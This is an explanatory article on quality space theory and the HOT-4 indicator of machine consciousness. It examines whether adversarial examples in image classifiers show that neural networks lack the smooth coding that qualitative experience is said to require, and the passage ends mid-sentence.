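# Adversarial examples and the smoothness of perceptual spaces in neural networks

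## What is a quality space, and why should its coding be smooth?

A quality space is a map of the experiences that a person or animal can have. Each experience is a point, and the distance between two points reflects how easily the subject tells the corresponding stimuli apart. Philosophers and psychologists use such maps to describe qualitative character, or what an experience is like for its subject, such as how red looks. Some consciousness researchers think the brain can hold such a map because its sensory neurons respond in a graded way, so that similar stimuli produce similar patterns of activity. They call this kind of coding smooth.

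If smooth coding means similar responses to similar stimuli, artificial neural networks seem to lack it. Since 2013, researchers have known how to make adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition network classifies them as something else. On some theories of consciousness, this apparent lack of smoothness bears on whether a machine's states could have qualitative character at all.

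### Describing a quality by its neighbours

People usually describe what red looks like by comparison, saying that it is a bit like orange or pink, less like blue, and nothing like the sound of a flute. Quality space theory treats a complete and precise set of such comparisons as a full description of the experience. Wilfrid Sellars worked with the idea in the 1950s, and Austen Clark and David Rosenthal later developed it in detail. Clark devoted the first chapter of *A Theory of Sentience* (2000) to it. Rosenthal's *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities* (2025) presents the theory as an answer to Thomas Nagel's claim that no objective account of conscious qualities is possible. Rosenthal thinks qualities seem impossible to describe only to someone who insists on describing them one at a time.

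Most people find scarlet and crimson fairly hard to tell apart but easily tell either from blue, so in their colour space scarlet and crimson lie close together and blue lies far off. According to quality space theory, colours look different because people can tell them apart. The philosopher Matthias Michel points out in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* that this reverses the common-sense explanation, which is that people can tell colours apart because they look different. On this theory, someone who could not tell red from green at all would not experience them differently.

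Rosenthal builds the map by starting from a physical stimulus, such as a patch of colour. The experimenter changes the colour by tiny amounts until the person can only just tell the new patch from the old one. Psychologists call this step a just noticeable difference and define it statistically, for instance as the point where the person indicates a difference on half of the trials. The experimenter then repeats the procedure from the new patch, in every direction in which the colour can vary, until a further change yields something the person cannot perceive, which marks an edge of the space. The distance between two colours depends on the number of steps between them. If, hypothetically, 12 steps separate scarlet from crimson and 90 separate scarlet from blue, then scarlet is much closer to crimson than to blue, whatever the physical size of each step.

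On Rosenthal's reading, Clark, and arguably Sellars too, instead derived the distances from people's judgments about how similar their own experiences are. Rosenthal objects that an experimenter controls which stimulus a person sees but cannot independently check which quality the person then experiences, or whether it is the same one as last time. Introspection is also coarse. Rosenthal cites experiments, reported by Diana Raffman, in which people judged two very slightly different colours to be identical but registered the difference when they had to match colours. A definition by felt similarity may also be circular, since it explains the character of one experience by the character of others that need explaining too. Discriminability avoids this circularity because it is an ability that an experimenter can measure from outside.

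A quality space built from discrimination tests shows how a system's perceptual states relate to one another, but not whether the system is conscious of any of them. Forced-choice tests, in which subjects must pick an answer even when they feel they are guessing, count as evidence of discrimination. So a subject can discriminate two stimuli without being conscious of any difference, and Rosenthal accepts that mental qualities can occur unconsciously.

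Indiscriminability is also not transitive. A person may fail to tell shade A from shade B, and B from C, and still be able to tell A from C. Indiscriminability therefore does not sort stimuli into separate classes, and Rosenthal represents qualities as small, overlapping regions of the space where Clark used points. This matters more for adversarial examples than for most purposes, because the whole change from one image to the other is too small for a person to notice.

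### Neural addresses

In 2022, Hakwan Lau, Matthias Michel, Joseph LeDoux and Stephen Fleming asked how a brain could hold such a space. They think it implausible that people explicitly consult a map of the space, because the full map would cover every possible experience across all the senses. They suggest that two properties of sensory coding provide the map implicitly.

The first is sparseness, which means that only a few sensory neurons need to fire to signal a given feature. In the extreme case, each neuron would respond to only one stimulus and carry a unique label. Real brains don't reach this extreme. A simple stimulus excites only a small number of cells in the visual cortex, but most neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to many different things. Where coding is sparse, the short list of neurons that a stimulus activates is something like its address.

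Smoothness makes distances between addresses meaningful. Scarlet and crimson activate partly overlapping groups of neurons, while blue activates a rather different group. Suppose ten neurons are each either on (1) or off (0). Scarlet switches on neurons 1, 2 and 3, crimson switches on 2, 3 and 4, and blue switches on 8, 9 and 10. The scarlet and crimson patterns differ at two neurons, so the straight-line distance between them is √2, or about 1.4. The scarlet and blue patterns differ at six neurons, so the distance is √6, or about 2.4. A mechanism with access only to the addresses could therefore determine that scarlet is more like crimson than like blue.

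Lau and colleagues contrast this with the mantis shrimp. They say its visual system codes colours as absolute categories, with sensors that either detect a given colour or do not, and allows no fine-grained comparison between colours. In the toy version, each colour has its own neuron, so every pair of colours is exactly √2 apart and red is no closer to purple than to green.

The shrimp's code in this toy version is as sparse as a code can be, so sparseness and smoothness conflict to some degree. Even in the smooth toy code, distance stops growing once two colours share no active neurons, so a green on neurons 5, 6 and 7 would be exactly as far from scarlet as blue is. A sparse code of this kind gives good information about near neighbours, but longer distances have to be calculated by adding up the short ones along the way, much as Rosenthal's method counts steps.

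Lau and colleagues cite two works as evidence that mammalian sensory cortex is smooth, but both are about smoothness in artificial neural networks, which is an odd basis for a claim about mammals. Fleming and Shea (2024) point to more direct evidence. They report that recent findings suggest similarities between patterns of neural activity can explain which experiences people find similar. This supports a link between neural distance and felt distance, but it does not settle how strict the smoothness has to be.

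A percept's address in the quality space is useful only if another part of the brain can interpret it. Lau and colleagues propose that a higher-order mechanism, which represents the brain's own sensory states, does this, and they place it in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. These areas send signals back to the sensory cortex that boost or suppress particular representations, so they must already contain some implicit record of which neurons stand for what. They liken this knowledge to a skill, which a person can have without being able to put it into words. Given a percept and the layout of the space, the mechanism has implicit information about how similar the percept is to everything else the senses can encode. In their view, this is how people know without effort what an experience is like.

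They also speculate about the format of the code. When people in one experiment imagined moving through a space of mixed odours, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex showed the hexagonal pattern that brains use to represent physical locations. But the participants had practised with that space, and the authors acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain uses such a code spontaneously.

Smell also poses a problem for the word "address". Phillips and Brown, in their review of Lau's 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*, note that olfactory areas lack the neat spatial organisation of visual areas. Lau responds that an address doesn't depend on physical position. If someone scrambled the positions of the neurons in a visual system but kept all the connections, the circuit would compute the same things. If Lau is right, the units of an artificial network can have addresses even though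 they have no meaningful physical arrangement.

Lau and colleagues hold that the quality of an experience is determined by its similarity to all other possible experiences, including those of other senses. Rosenthal rejects this as an unfounded holism. For Rosenthal, a quality depends only on its barely discriminable neighbours, and no chain of just noticeable differences leads from a colour to a sound. So a single bad distance in the space would, strictly, affect every quality on Lau's account but only nearby ones on Rosenthal's.

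### What smooth codes are good for

Lau and colleagues argue that smooth, sparse codes also help animals learn. They allow graded generalisation, in which an animal extends what it learns about one stimulus to others in proportion to their similarity, because similar stimuli activate some of the same neurons. The same code helps with novelty detection. If a pattern of activity has not occurred before in a given setting, the stimulus is probably new, and the pattern's overlap with earlier ones still shows what the stimulus resembles.

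Their main example is the fruit fly's olfactory system, where a relatively small set of neurons projects to a much larger one and the code becomes sparser. Circuits modelled on this arrangement outperformed some of the best computer algorithms of the time at finding similar items and detecting new ones. A code like the mantis shrimp's, they say, could not provide these benefits even in principle.

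This is a decent reason to expect evolution to favour smooth codes, but it is much weaker evidence that smooth codes have anything to do with how experiences feel. On Lau and colleagues' theory, smoothness supplies the qualities of experience, but the higher-order mechanism is needed to make them conscious. They think flies probably lack this mechanism, so flies may well not be conscious even if their codes are smooth.

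### From a theory of consciousness to HOT-4

Neurons that normally signal a face can also fire because of random noise, or because the person is holding a face in memory or expecting to see one. Believing every such signal would lead to serious mistakes. Perceptual reality monitoring theory, which Lau developed and Michel sets out in detail, therefore posits a mechanism that distinguishes reliable signals about the present world from activity the brain has generated itself. Michel calls this mechanism the discriminator.

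The discriminator's output has two parts. One is a pointer, a term from computer science for a symbol that gives the address of some stored information without copying it. The other is a verdict on that information, roughly "the signal at address 101 reflects the world as it is right now". When the pointer reaches the system that forms beliefs, the perceptual state is conscious, and the person has a strong disposition to believe what it represents. The disposition is stubborn, which would explain why a visual illusion persists after someone has explained the trick. (The name "discriminator" comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to detect fakes that another produces. Despite the shared word, these are a different thing from adversarial examples.)

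As Michel says, this explains why some states are conscious and others are not, but not why conscious states feel the way they do. Michel uses quality space theory to explain the latter, and imagines a robot whose red and blue sensors give nearly identical signals. Its discriminator would send pointers to the same address for both colours, and the robot might report that people call the surfaces "red" and "blue" but that they are the same to it.

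Michel thinks perceptual reality monitoring can be paired with quality spaces but would also work with other theories of qualitative character. Lau, however, connects the two more closely, arguing that deciding that a signal reflects the present world also determines what the experience is like, in terms of its similarity to all other possible experiences (in a book passage reproduced in Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*). Phillips and Brown explain that if similar sensory states have similar addresses, a mechanism that refers to states by their addresses already has access to their similarity structure.

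Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) brought the idea into the debate about machine consciousness in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 researchers, including Michel and Fleming, used several scientific theories of consciousness to derive 14 properties to look for in an AI system. Their working hypothesis was that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs them. Four of the properties come from higher-order theories, and the fourth of these, HOT-4, is "Sparse and smooth coding generating a 'quality space'".

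The derivation of HOT-4 has three steps. According to perceptual reality monitoring theory, there is no consciousness without qualities. According to quality space theory, having qualities depends on implicit knowledge of a similarity space. Theuncertain third step is that this knowledge depends on sparse and smooth coding, which Butlin and colleagues introduce only as "one hypothesis". Adversarial examples therefore threaten the part of HOT-4 with the most tentative support. Butlin and colleagues do not endorse HOT-4 as a necessary condition for consciousness, and they think AI systems can meet it fairly easily because all deep networks have smooth representation spaces.

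### Networks and the images that fool them

An image enters a neural network as a long list of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on. The final layer gives a score to each possible label, such as "school bus" or "ostrich". Training adjusts the weights until the right labels get the high scores.

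The values that an input produces in one layer are its representation in that layer. If the layer has 1,000 units, the representation is a list of 1,000 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. It is the natural counterpart of a neural address. *Engineering Sentience* (2025), a proposal for building sentient machines, measures the similarity of two stimuli by the distance between their points:

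d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = ‖Sᵢ − Sⱼ‖

The distance between two stimuli is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their lists, as in the ten-neuron example. A stimulus's distances to all the others then have the same role in the network as its position in a quality space has for a person.

There were good reasons to hope that these spaces would resemble human ones. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, describes how deep networks came to seem promising as models of human perception, including human judgments of similarity. The discovery of adversarial examples dampened this enthusiasm. Buckner reports that the discoverers worried that networks were a "Potemkin village", impressive on ordinary images but exposed as fake by unusual ones.

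A network that correctly labels a photograph of a school bus may label it an ostrich after someone adds a pattern to the pixels that is too faint for anyone to notice. A random pattern of the same strength would usually leave the label unchanged. An attacker finds the right pattern by optimisation, adjusting the pixels step by step to push the network towards the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, likens the resulting images to perceptual illusions, except that algorithms generate them, whereas people craft the illusions that fool humans by hand.

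*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, brought adversarial examples to wide attention in deep learning and described them as a failure of smoothness. By smoothness, they meant the assumption that a network will correctly label inputs very close to an image it already classifies correctly. They concluded that this assumption does not hold for deep networks.

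### The argument

Put together, these claims seem to show that many networks lack something that qualitative character requires:

1. A system's perceptual states have qualitative character only if the system codes stimuli smoothly.
2. Smooth coding keeps indiscriminable stimuli close together in the space of representations.
3. The two images in an adversarial pair are indiscriminable, yet the network represents them far apart.
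4. So a network that is vulnerable to adversarial examples fails the smoothness condition.

No author is known to defend all four steps, and the argument is best treated as a combination of premises from different people. The first step turns the proposal of Lau and colleagues into a strict requirement. The second spells out what they seem to mean by smoothness, though they never state it as a bound on distances. The third comes from Szegedy and colleagues' work in machine learning, which did not discuss consciousness. Butlin and colleagues do not mention adversarial examples when they derive HOT-4 or discuss how to build it. As Phillips and Brown present Lau's book, it bases its case for quality spaces on pointers and overlapping neural codes, and does not use adversarial examples.

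The bus and ostrich example does not fully support the third premise. A changed label shows that the two representations fall on different sides of a boundary, which can happen even when they are very close together. "Indiscriminable" also has two meanings here. In quality space theory, it always means indiscriminable to the subject whose space it is. In an adversarial pair, it means that people cannot tell the images apart, though the network evidently can, since it gives them different labels.

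## In what senses can a network be smooth?

Butlin and colleagues hold that all deep networks have smooth representation spaces, while Szegedy and colleagues concluded from adversarial examples that smoothness fails in deep networks. Both can be right, because "smooth" covers at least five different properties:

- A code is graded if it places stimuli along a continuum instead of sorting them into absolute categories.
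- A code is continuous if its output never jumps, and differentiable if it also has a definite slope at every point.
- A code has a small Lipschitz constant if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by much.
- A code meets a spectral limit if it devotes little enough of its activity to fine detail.
- A code agrees with a perceiver if stimuli that the perceiver struggles to tell apart have nearby representations.

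Adversarial examples are evidence that a network's output can change sharply with small changes to ordinary photographs, so they bear on its Lipschitz constant. They also bear on whether the network agrees with human perceivers, but they are compatible with a graded, differentiable code. Their relation to the spectral limit is less clear. Neuroscientists proposed the limit as a possible explanation of adversarial vulnerability, but later experiments have given mixed results.

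### Graded codes

Butlin and colleagues give two reasons for calling deep networks smooth. One is that each layer has a continuous range of possible activations, which codes for the range of possible inputs. The other is that smoothness would explain how networks handle new inputs. A new photograph may produce an activation pattern that a layer has never had before, but later layers can still process it correctly if similar patterns occurred in training.

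Roughly, HOT-4 requires a continuous range of activations. Butlin and colleagues contrast this with a set of absolute categories, like the mantis shrimp's. Nearly all modern networks have continuous activations. The exceptions include networks whose units can only be on or off and networks that replace each representation with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook.

This is easy to satisfy, because it concerns the values a unit could take, not the ones it does take. A unit whose output can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 may in practice sit almost always at one end or the other, in which case it effectively codes a category. The other half of HOT-4, sparseness, pushes networks in this direction. Butlin and colleagues suggest making a code sparse with functions such as SoftMax, in which high values suppress low ones. If the suppression is strong enough, only one unit stays active for each stimulus,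 as in the mantis shrimp's code.

Adversarial examples don't show that a network's code is categorical. If an experimenter gradually increases an adversarial pattern from zero to full strength, the activations pass through intermediate values. The label does change suddenly at some point, but this is unavoidable. Jin, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying the generalization error in deep learning in terms of data distribution* that a function that gives every image exactly one label cannot be continuous unless it gives them all the same label. They get round this by letting ambiguous images have several correct labels, which creates a buffer zone between categories.

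The argument from new inputs has some support. Jin and colleagues found that a network's error on unseen images tracked their estimate of its smoothness during training. But success on new photographs shows only that a network is stable under the kinds of difference that usually separate photographs. An adversarial pattern is an unusual difference that random noise would almost never produce. A network can therefore be smooth in most directions and very steep in a few, and Butlin and colleagues' argument does not cover the steep ones.

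### Continuous and differentiable functions

Lau and colleagues cite two machine-learning works on smoothness, and both help clarify what the word could mean. One is Jin and colleagues' paper. The other is *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020), which calls smoothness "a broad, vague, catch all term".

In one standard definition, a function is smooth to order n if its nth derivative exists and is continuous. Rosca and colleagues think this is not very useful for describing networks, because differentiability is such a local property. It describes how the function behaves as the distance between two inputs approaches zero, but doesn't limit how much the function can change between two inputs a small distance apart.

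A single unit is enough to show the problem. The function tanh follows an S-shaped curve and turns any number into a value between −1 and 1. A unit with a weight of 1,000 computes

f(x) = tanh(1000x)

This function is infinitely differentiable everywhere. Yet raising the input by 0.001, from −0.0005 to 0.0005, raises the output from about −0.46 to about 0.46, a change of nearly half the unit's range. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.9 both give outputs so close to 1 that an ordinary computer stores them as the same number. For most purposes this unit has two categories, "negative" and "positive", even though its output never jumps.

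Continuity rules out almost nothing that an experimenter could observe. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so some differentiable function fits any finite table of stimuli and responses, including the mantis shrimp's. Digital images are a finite set, since each pixel has a finite number of brightness levels. If "all deep networks are smooth" means that they compute continuous functions, the claim is true of ordinary networks but gives no reason to think that their representations preserve similarity.

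### Limits on steepness

Rosca and colleagues prefer the idea of a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the outputs can move for a given distance between inputs. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂. For tanh(1000x), K is 1,000.

Jin and colleagues define smoothness in a closely related way. They choose a tolerance for change in the output, then find how close two inputs must be to guarantee a smaller change. A network is smoother when this distance is larger. For tanh(1000x) and a tolerance of 0.92, the distance is about 0.001. In general, it is at least the tolerance divided by the Lipschitz constant K.

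Computing this distance exactly is impractical for a network with image inputs, so Jin and colleagues estimate it from the weights, using the fact that Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds into another. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the whole network can stretch it by a factor of at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The true constant may be much lower, because the direction one layer stretches most may be one in which the previous layer's output hardly varies.

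By this estimate, networks become less smooth as they grow, and depth matters more than width. The amount of training data makes little difference. Some of the effect of depth may come from the method, since the estimate multiplies more factors for a deeper network. But the result suggests that smoothness is a matter of degree, and that a network could lose much of it while remaining continuous.

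A Lipschitz constant can describe the whole input space or only a part of it. The function tanh(1000x) has a constant of 1,000 overall but is practically flat between 0.1 and 0.9. Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so a network's global constant may reflect a steep slope among images that look like static. Rosca and colleagues therefore object to constraints that apply everywhere. In a small demonstration, they forced the constant down to 1 by restricting every layer, and the network's accuracy fell sharply. Penalising steep slopes only around the training data reduced accuracy much less.

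It seems reasonable to make the same allowance for a quality space and require smoothness only among stimuli that the subject might encounter. Adversarial examples would still count against a network's smoothness, because an adversarial image lies very close to a real photograph.

An adversarial perturbation of a given size implies a steeper network if the network was more confident in its original label. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 12 for "school bus" and 4 for "ostrich", and a perturbation of length 0.5 reverses their order. The lead of 8 disappeared within a distance of 0.5, so somewhere along the way it fell at a rate of at least 16 per unit of distance. If the lead had been only 0.1, the same flip would imply a rate of at least 0.2. Rosca and colleagues describe a result by Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues that uses this reasoning in reverse to show that a perturbation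 can't change the label if it is smaller than the lead divided by the Lipschitz constant, up to a fixed factor.

Confident mistakes on adversarial images are good evidence that a network's final scores change steeply with small changes to the image. They are weaker evidence about its hidden layers, where most people would look for a counterpart of sensory coding. A hidden representation that changes gradually, followed by a steep final layer, would produce the same mistakes.

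The size of K also depends on the distance measure and the scale of the activations. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every number changes by one brightness step out of 255, the largest single change is about 0.004 of the full range, but the straight-line distance between the two images is about 1.5 times that range. Doubling every activation in a layer doubles K without changing which stimuli are nearer to which. A quality space depends on relative distances, so K alone provides rather little information about it. It is more useful to compare how far an adversarial perturbation shifts the activations with the ordinary distance between the activations for images of different things.

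A code can also be too smooth. A function that gives every stimulus the same output has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and a system that relied on it would have no quality space at all. It would be a worse case of Michel's robot, whose red and blue sensors give nearly the same signal. Rosca and colleagues mention a two-sided version of the Lipschitz condition, which avoids this:

K₁ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K₂ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

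The right-hand side prevents small differences from becoming large ones, and the left-hand side prevents different inputs from being mapped too close together. A quality space seems to need something like both, but with a better measure of difference than pixel distance.

### How variation spreads across a population

Neuroscientists can study smoothness using only recordings of how a population of neurons responds to many stimuli. Each stimulus produces one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are neurons. The first principal component is the direction in which these points have the most variance. Each later component is the direction with the most variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

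If a few components hold nearly all the variance, the neurons largely repeat one another, so the code is robust but can't carry much detail. If the variance is spread over thousands of components, the code can carry much more detail, but tiny differences between stimuli may have large effects.

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing large sets of images. The variance of the nth principal component of the neural responses fell roughly as 1/n, so the 100th component had about a tenth of the variance of the 10th. Photographs have a similar statistical pattern, but the 1/n decline persisted after the researchers removed that pattern from the images.

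They also proved a limit on how slowly the variances can fall. For the code to be differentiable, the variance of the nth component must fall off faster than

n^−(1 + 2/d)

where d is the number of dimensions along which the stimuli vary. If the variances fall as n^−α, the exponent α must therefore be greater than 1 + 2/d. For stimuli that vary in only one way, the exponent must exceed 3. For natural images, d is very large, so the limit is only slightly above 1.

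If the variances fall more slowly than this, the code becomes fractal, with wrinkles at every scale. A simple example is a long row of neurons, each of which switches on when a light's brightness passes its own threshold. The patterns for two brightnesses differ at exactly those neurons whose thresholds lie between them, and the distance between the patterns is the square root of the number of such neurons. Making the brightnesses 100 times closer therefore brings the patterns only 10 times closer. As neurons are added and the brightnesses get closer, the ratio of the distance between patterns to the difference in brightness grows without limit. The variances in this code fall as n⁻², which is too slow for a code for a one-dimensional stimulus to be smooth.

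In the ten-neuron colour code that illustrated Lau and colleagues' proposal, distances also grow with the square root of the number of neurons that differ. So a code with enough neurons can have exactly the overlap that Lau and colleagues describe and still be fractal in Stringer and colleagues' sense.

The table below compares the limit with the exponents for mouse visual cortex. Its last column comes from *Towards Unifying Smooth Neural Codes with Adversarially Robust Representations* (Schaeffer, Casademunt and Mudur, 2019), which repeats the analysis on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

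| Stimuli | Exponent must exceed | Mouse visual cortex | Small CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 1 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 8 dimensions | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.21 |
| 4 dimensions | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.20 |
| 1 dimension | 3 | 3.51 | 1.20 |

In the mouse, the exponent rises as the stimuli become simpler and stays slightly above the limit for each set of stimuli. The code therefore seems to hold about as much detail as it can while remaining smooth. Stringer and colleagues conjectured that deep networks might be vulnerable to adversarial examples because their exponents fall below the limit, where codes are fractal.

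Pospisil and Pillow (2025), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, revised the mouse result using better ways to estimate these variances from noisy recordings. They found that a single exponent does not fit mouse visual cortex well. The variances of the early components follow one exponent and those of the later components another, and the later ones fall faster than Stringer and colleagues reported. This makes the mouse's code lower-dimensional than it first appeared and puts it further from the limit, which weakens the idea that the brain sits right at the edge of smoothness.

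### Spectral tests on artificial networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the conjecture on eleven networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fed 3,000 images into each network and measured the variances in the second-to-last layer. The variances fell faster than the limit requires in every network, so all the codes were on the smooth side of the limit. (The preprint sometimes reverses the inequality, but a larger exponent means a faster fall.) All eleven networks were of types known to be vulnerable to adversarial attack.

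They then measured the exponents in four versions of another network. Three had undergone adversarial training, in which a network is trained on perturbed images until it resists them. The exponents were around 4 in all four versions, including the one with ordinary training. They also used a penalty during training to push their own small networks towards the fractal side. Some of these became more resistant to attack than networks on the smooth side, and others less resistant.

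This student preprint examined only one layer of each network, and it estimated the exponents for the ImageNet networks from a fairly short range of components, the 10th to the 100th. The researchers also tried to penalise steepness directly and found no benefit, but they say they have little confidence in this result because with their software they could penalise only a rough approximation of the quantity they wanted. The main finding doesn't depend on that experiment. If networks can be vulnerable while their second-to-last layers pass the spectral test, a fractal code in that layer cannot be the general explanation.

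*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) reports a result that fits the conjecture better. The study compared ordinary and robust versions of two image-recognition networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. A robust network is one that is seldom fooled by perturbations within a stated size limit. In layers throughout both networks, the robust version had a higher exponent than the ordinary one. Even the robust versions had exponents well below 1, which would put them on the fractal side, and Kong and colleagues note that attackers can still fool them. They also found an exponent close to 1 in recordings from the primary visual cortex of macaques, though these covered only 166 neurons.

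They also looked for the source of the slow fall. Early components tend to reflect coarse features of an image and later ones fine features, so a slow fall means that much of the activity reflects fine detail. When they showed the networks patches with stripes of different widths, many units in the ordinary networks responded most to the finest stripes, whereas relatively few cells in the macaque do. The robust networks had fewer such units, but still many more than the macaque. This suggests how the exponent might be related to adversarial examples, since an attacker can exploit a network's strong response to fine patterns that people barely notice.

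Schaeffer and colleagues found exponents above 1 in ImageNet networks, while Kong and colleagues found exponents well below 1. The discrepancy is probably due in part to their measuring different things. Kong and colleagues examined many layers and fitted the exponent to components 10 to 999, a much longer range than Schaeffer and colleagues used. A network's exponent evidently depends on how it is measured.

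Correlations of this kind can't show that the spectrum causes robustness, so other researchers have changed the spectrum and tested the effect. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) trained networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with a penalty for departing from a 1/n spectrum. A network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units became significantly more resistant to two standard attacks, without training on adversarial images. The gain was modest, and Nassar and colleagues say it fell far short of the best defences.

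Nassar and colleagues interpret this as support for Stringer and colleagues' theory, but the support is odd. The penalty made the network's code much higher-dimensional by spreading the variance over more components, which moves a code towards the fractal side, yet the network became more robust. In Kong and colleagues' comparison, the robust networks had the lower-dimensional codes. Nassar and colleagues also had to guess the limit, because nobody knows the number of dimensions, d, along which handwritten digits vary. They assumed that d was large enough to make the limit about 1. If d were 10, the limit would be 1.2, and the 1/n spectrum they imposed would decay too slowly to satisfy it.

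Their second experiment shows that one layer's spectrum does not determine how robust a network is. They altered the middle layer of a network with three hidden layers so that all the layer's components had equal variance, the flattest spectrum possible. The network became very fragile. Imposing a 1/n spectrum on the last hidden layer did not restore robustness in a plain network, but it helped in a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters all over the image.

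*Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) describes a wider search, in which the researchers imposed a range of exponents on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theory suggested that an exponent near 1 would be best because it gives the most detailed code that is still smooth. The results did not support this. The researchers speculate that brains benefit from more dimensions than these networks do because brains must handle a much wider variety of stimuli and tasks.

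The most recent test gives the conjecture some support. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) compares ordinary training with a local learning method called GAL. Under both methods, the variances decayed with one exponent for the earlier components and another for the later ones, much as they seem to in the mouse. The variances of the later components decayed more slowly under ordinary training, which also produced less robust networks. The paper attributes the weaker robustness to the slower decay. That may be correct, but the two methods differ in other ways that could affect both the decay and the robustness.

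### Why differentiable networks pass almost automatically

These results are less puzzling because the spectral limit is a weak constraint. Stringer and colleagues proved that the variances of a differentiable code must eventually fall fast enough to satisfy it. Ordinary networks are differentiable except at some kinks, so all of them should satisfy the limit trivially, as Schaeffer and colleagues remark in their conclusion. The theorem also applies as the number of neurons goes to infinity. A layer with 1,000 units has only 1,000 components, and every variance after that is zero.

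A single unit that computes tanh(1000x) easily passes the spectral test, because its one component holds all the variance. Yet it can turn an input difference of 0.001 into an output difference of 0.92. Multiplying every activation by 1,000 also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 1,000 but leaves the exponent unchanged. Differentiability requires the variance to fall fast enough across components, but this doesn't guarantee that a network responds weakly enough to small input changes to resist an attack.

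The row of brightness neurons also helps explain how Kong and colleagues could find exponents below the limit in networks that cannot really be fractal. Suppose that brightness x runs from −1 to 1 and that each neuron computes tanh(1000(x − c)) instead of switching on abruptly at its threshold c. Every neuron is now differentiable, but the variances still fall at close to n⁻² for the first few hundred components, because the code looks abrupt at any scale coarser than about a thousandth. The variances fall much faster after that. A researcher who fitted an exponent to components 10 to 300 would get about 2, which is below the limit of 3, and would classify a differentiable code as fractal.

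The small CIFAR-10 network in the table is probably a case of this. Its exponent of 1.20 for one-dimensional stimuli is far below the limit of 3, although the network is built from the usual continuous parts. So an exponent below the limit, over a finite range of components, is best read as a sign that the code is steep at those scales. On this reading, Kong and colleagues' finding still means that less of their robust networks' activity goes to fine detail, but this is a difference in degree of steepness, and the limit of 1 + 2/d has no special importance for it.

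### Agreement with a perceiver

All of these measures compute the distance between two stimuli from the stimuli themselves, usually from their pixels. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a finely textured photograph sideways by one pixel can change many of its pixel values substantially, though hardly anyone would see the difference, while changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into an 8. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues found that networks can fail because they respond too little to changes that matter for the task, which Rosca and colleagues describe as too much smoothness with respect to the wrong metric.

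The obvious remedy is to replace pixel distance with a measure of how easily a perceiver can tell stimuli apart. A code is then smooth if stimuli that are hard to tell apart have nearby representations, and stimuli that are easier to tell apart have more distant ones. This kind of smoothness is the one that matters for a quality space, because Lau and colleagues' higher-order mechanism has to judge similarity from neural distance. Neither a graded code nor a differentiable one guarantees that neural distance will match perceived similarity. For example, tanh(1000x) is infinitely differentiable, but a mechanism that judged similarity from its output would treat inputs of 0.1 and 0.9 as the same and inputs of −0.0005 and 0.0005 as very different.

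Butlin and colleagues touch on this kind of smoothness when they mention evidence that the similarities between images in a deep network resemble those in human visual cortex, though they add that later studies have complicated this finding. All deep networks could have continuous activations even if this resemblance did not hold. Butlin and colleagues' confidence that HOT-4 is easy to meet rests mainly on gradedness and continuity, but the theory behind HOT-4 requires distances that match discriminability.

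Adversarial examples bear most directly on this last property, at least if the perceiver is a human being and not the network itself. A code that agrees with human perception should keep the two images of an adversarial pair close together, but how close depends on how perceptual distance is defined. Suppose the distance is zero whenever a person cannot tell two stimuli apart. A Lipschitz condition would then require the two representations to be identical, because any constant times zero is zero. But indiscriminability is not transitive, so a chain of indiscriminable pairs can connect two stimuli that the person easily tells apart, and the condition would require those to have the same representation too. Since long enough chains can connect any two colours, the whole colour space would be mapped to a single point.

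Any workable smoothness condition must therefore allow indiscriminable stimuli to have slightly different representations. Human sensory codes presumably also contain such differences, since small differences must add up to large ones across a series of stimuli in which each is indiscriminable from the next. A sensible limit would be the distance between representations that normally corresponds to a just noticeable difference. An adversarial pair violates the condition if its representations are much further apart than that.

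## How far can an imperceptible change move a network's representation?

Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in 2013, showing that a small change can fool a network and that such a change has little in common with random noise. They counted wrong labels but did not compare distances between hidden representations, so they did not establish how far these changes move a representation. Two years later, another group measured those distances and found that a barely visible change can give a photograph nearly the same representation as an unrelated one.

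### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network assign l to x + r. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for a deep network, so they settled for an approximation and searched for an r that minimises

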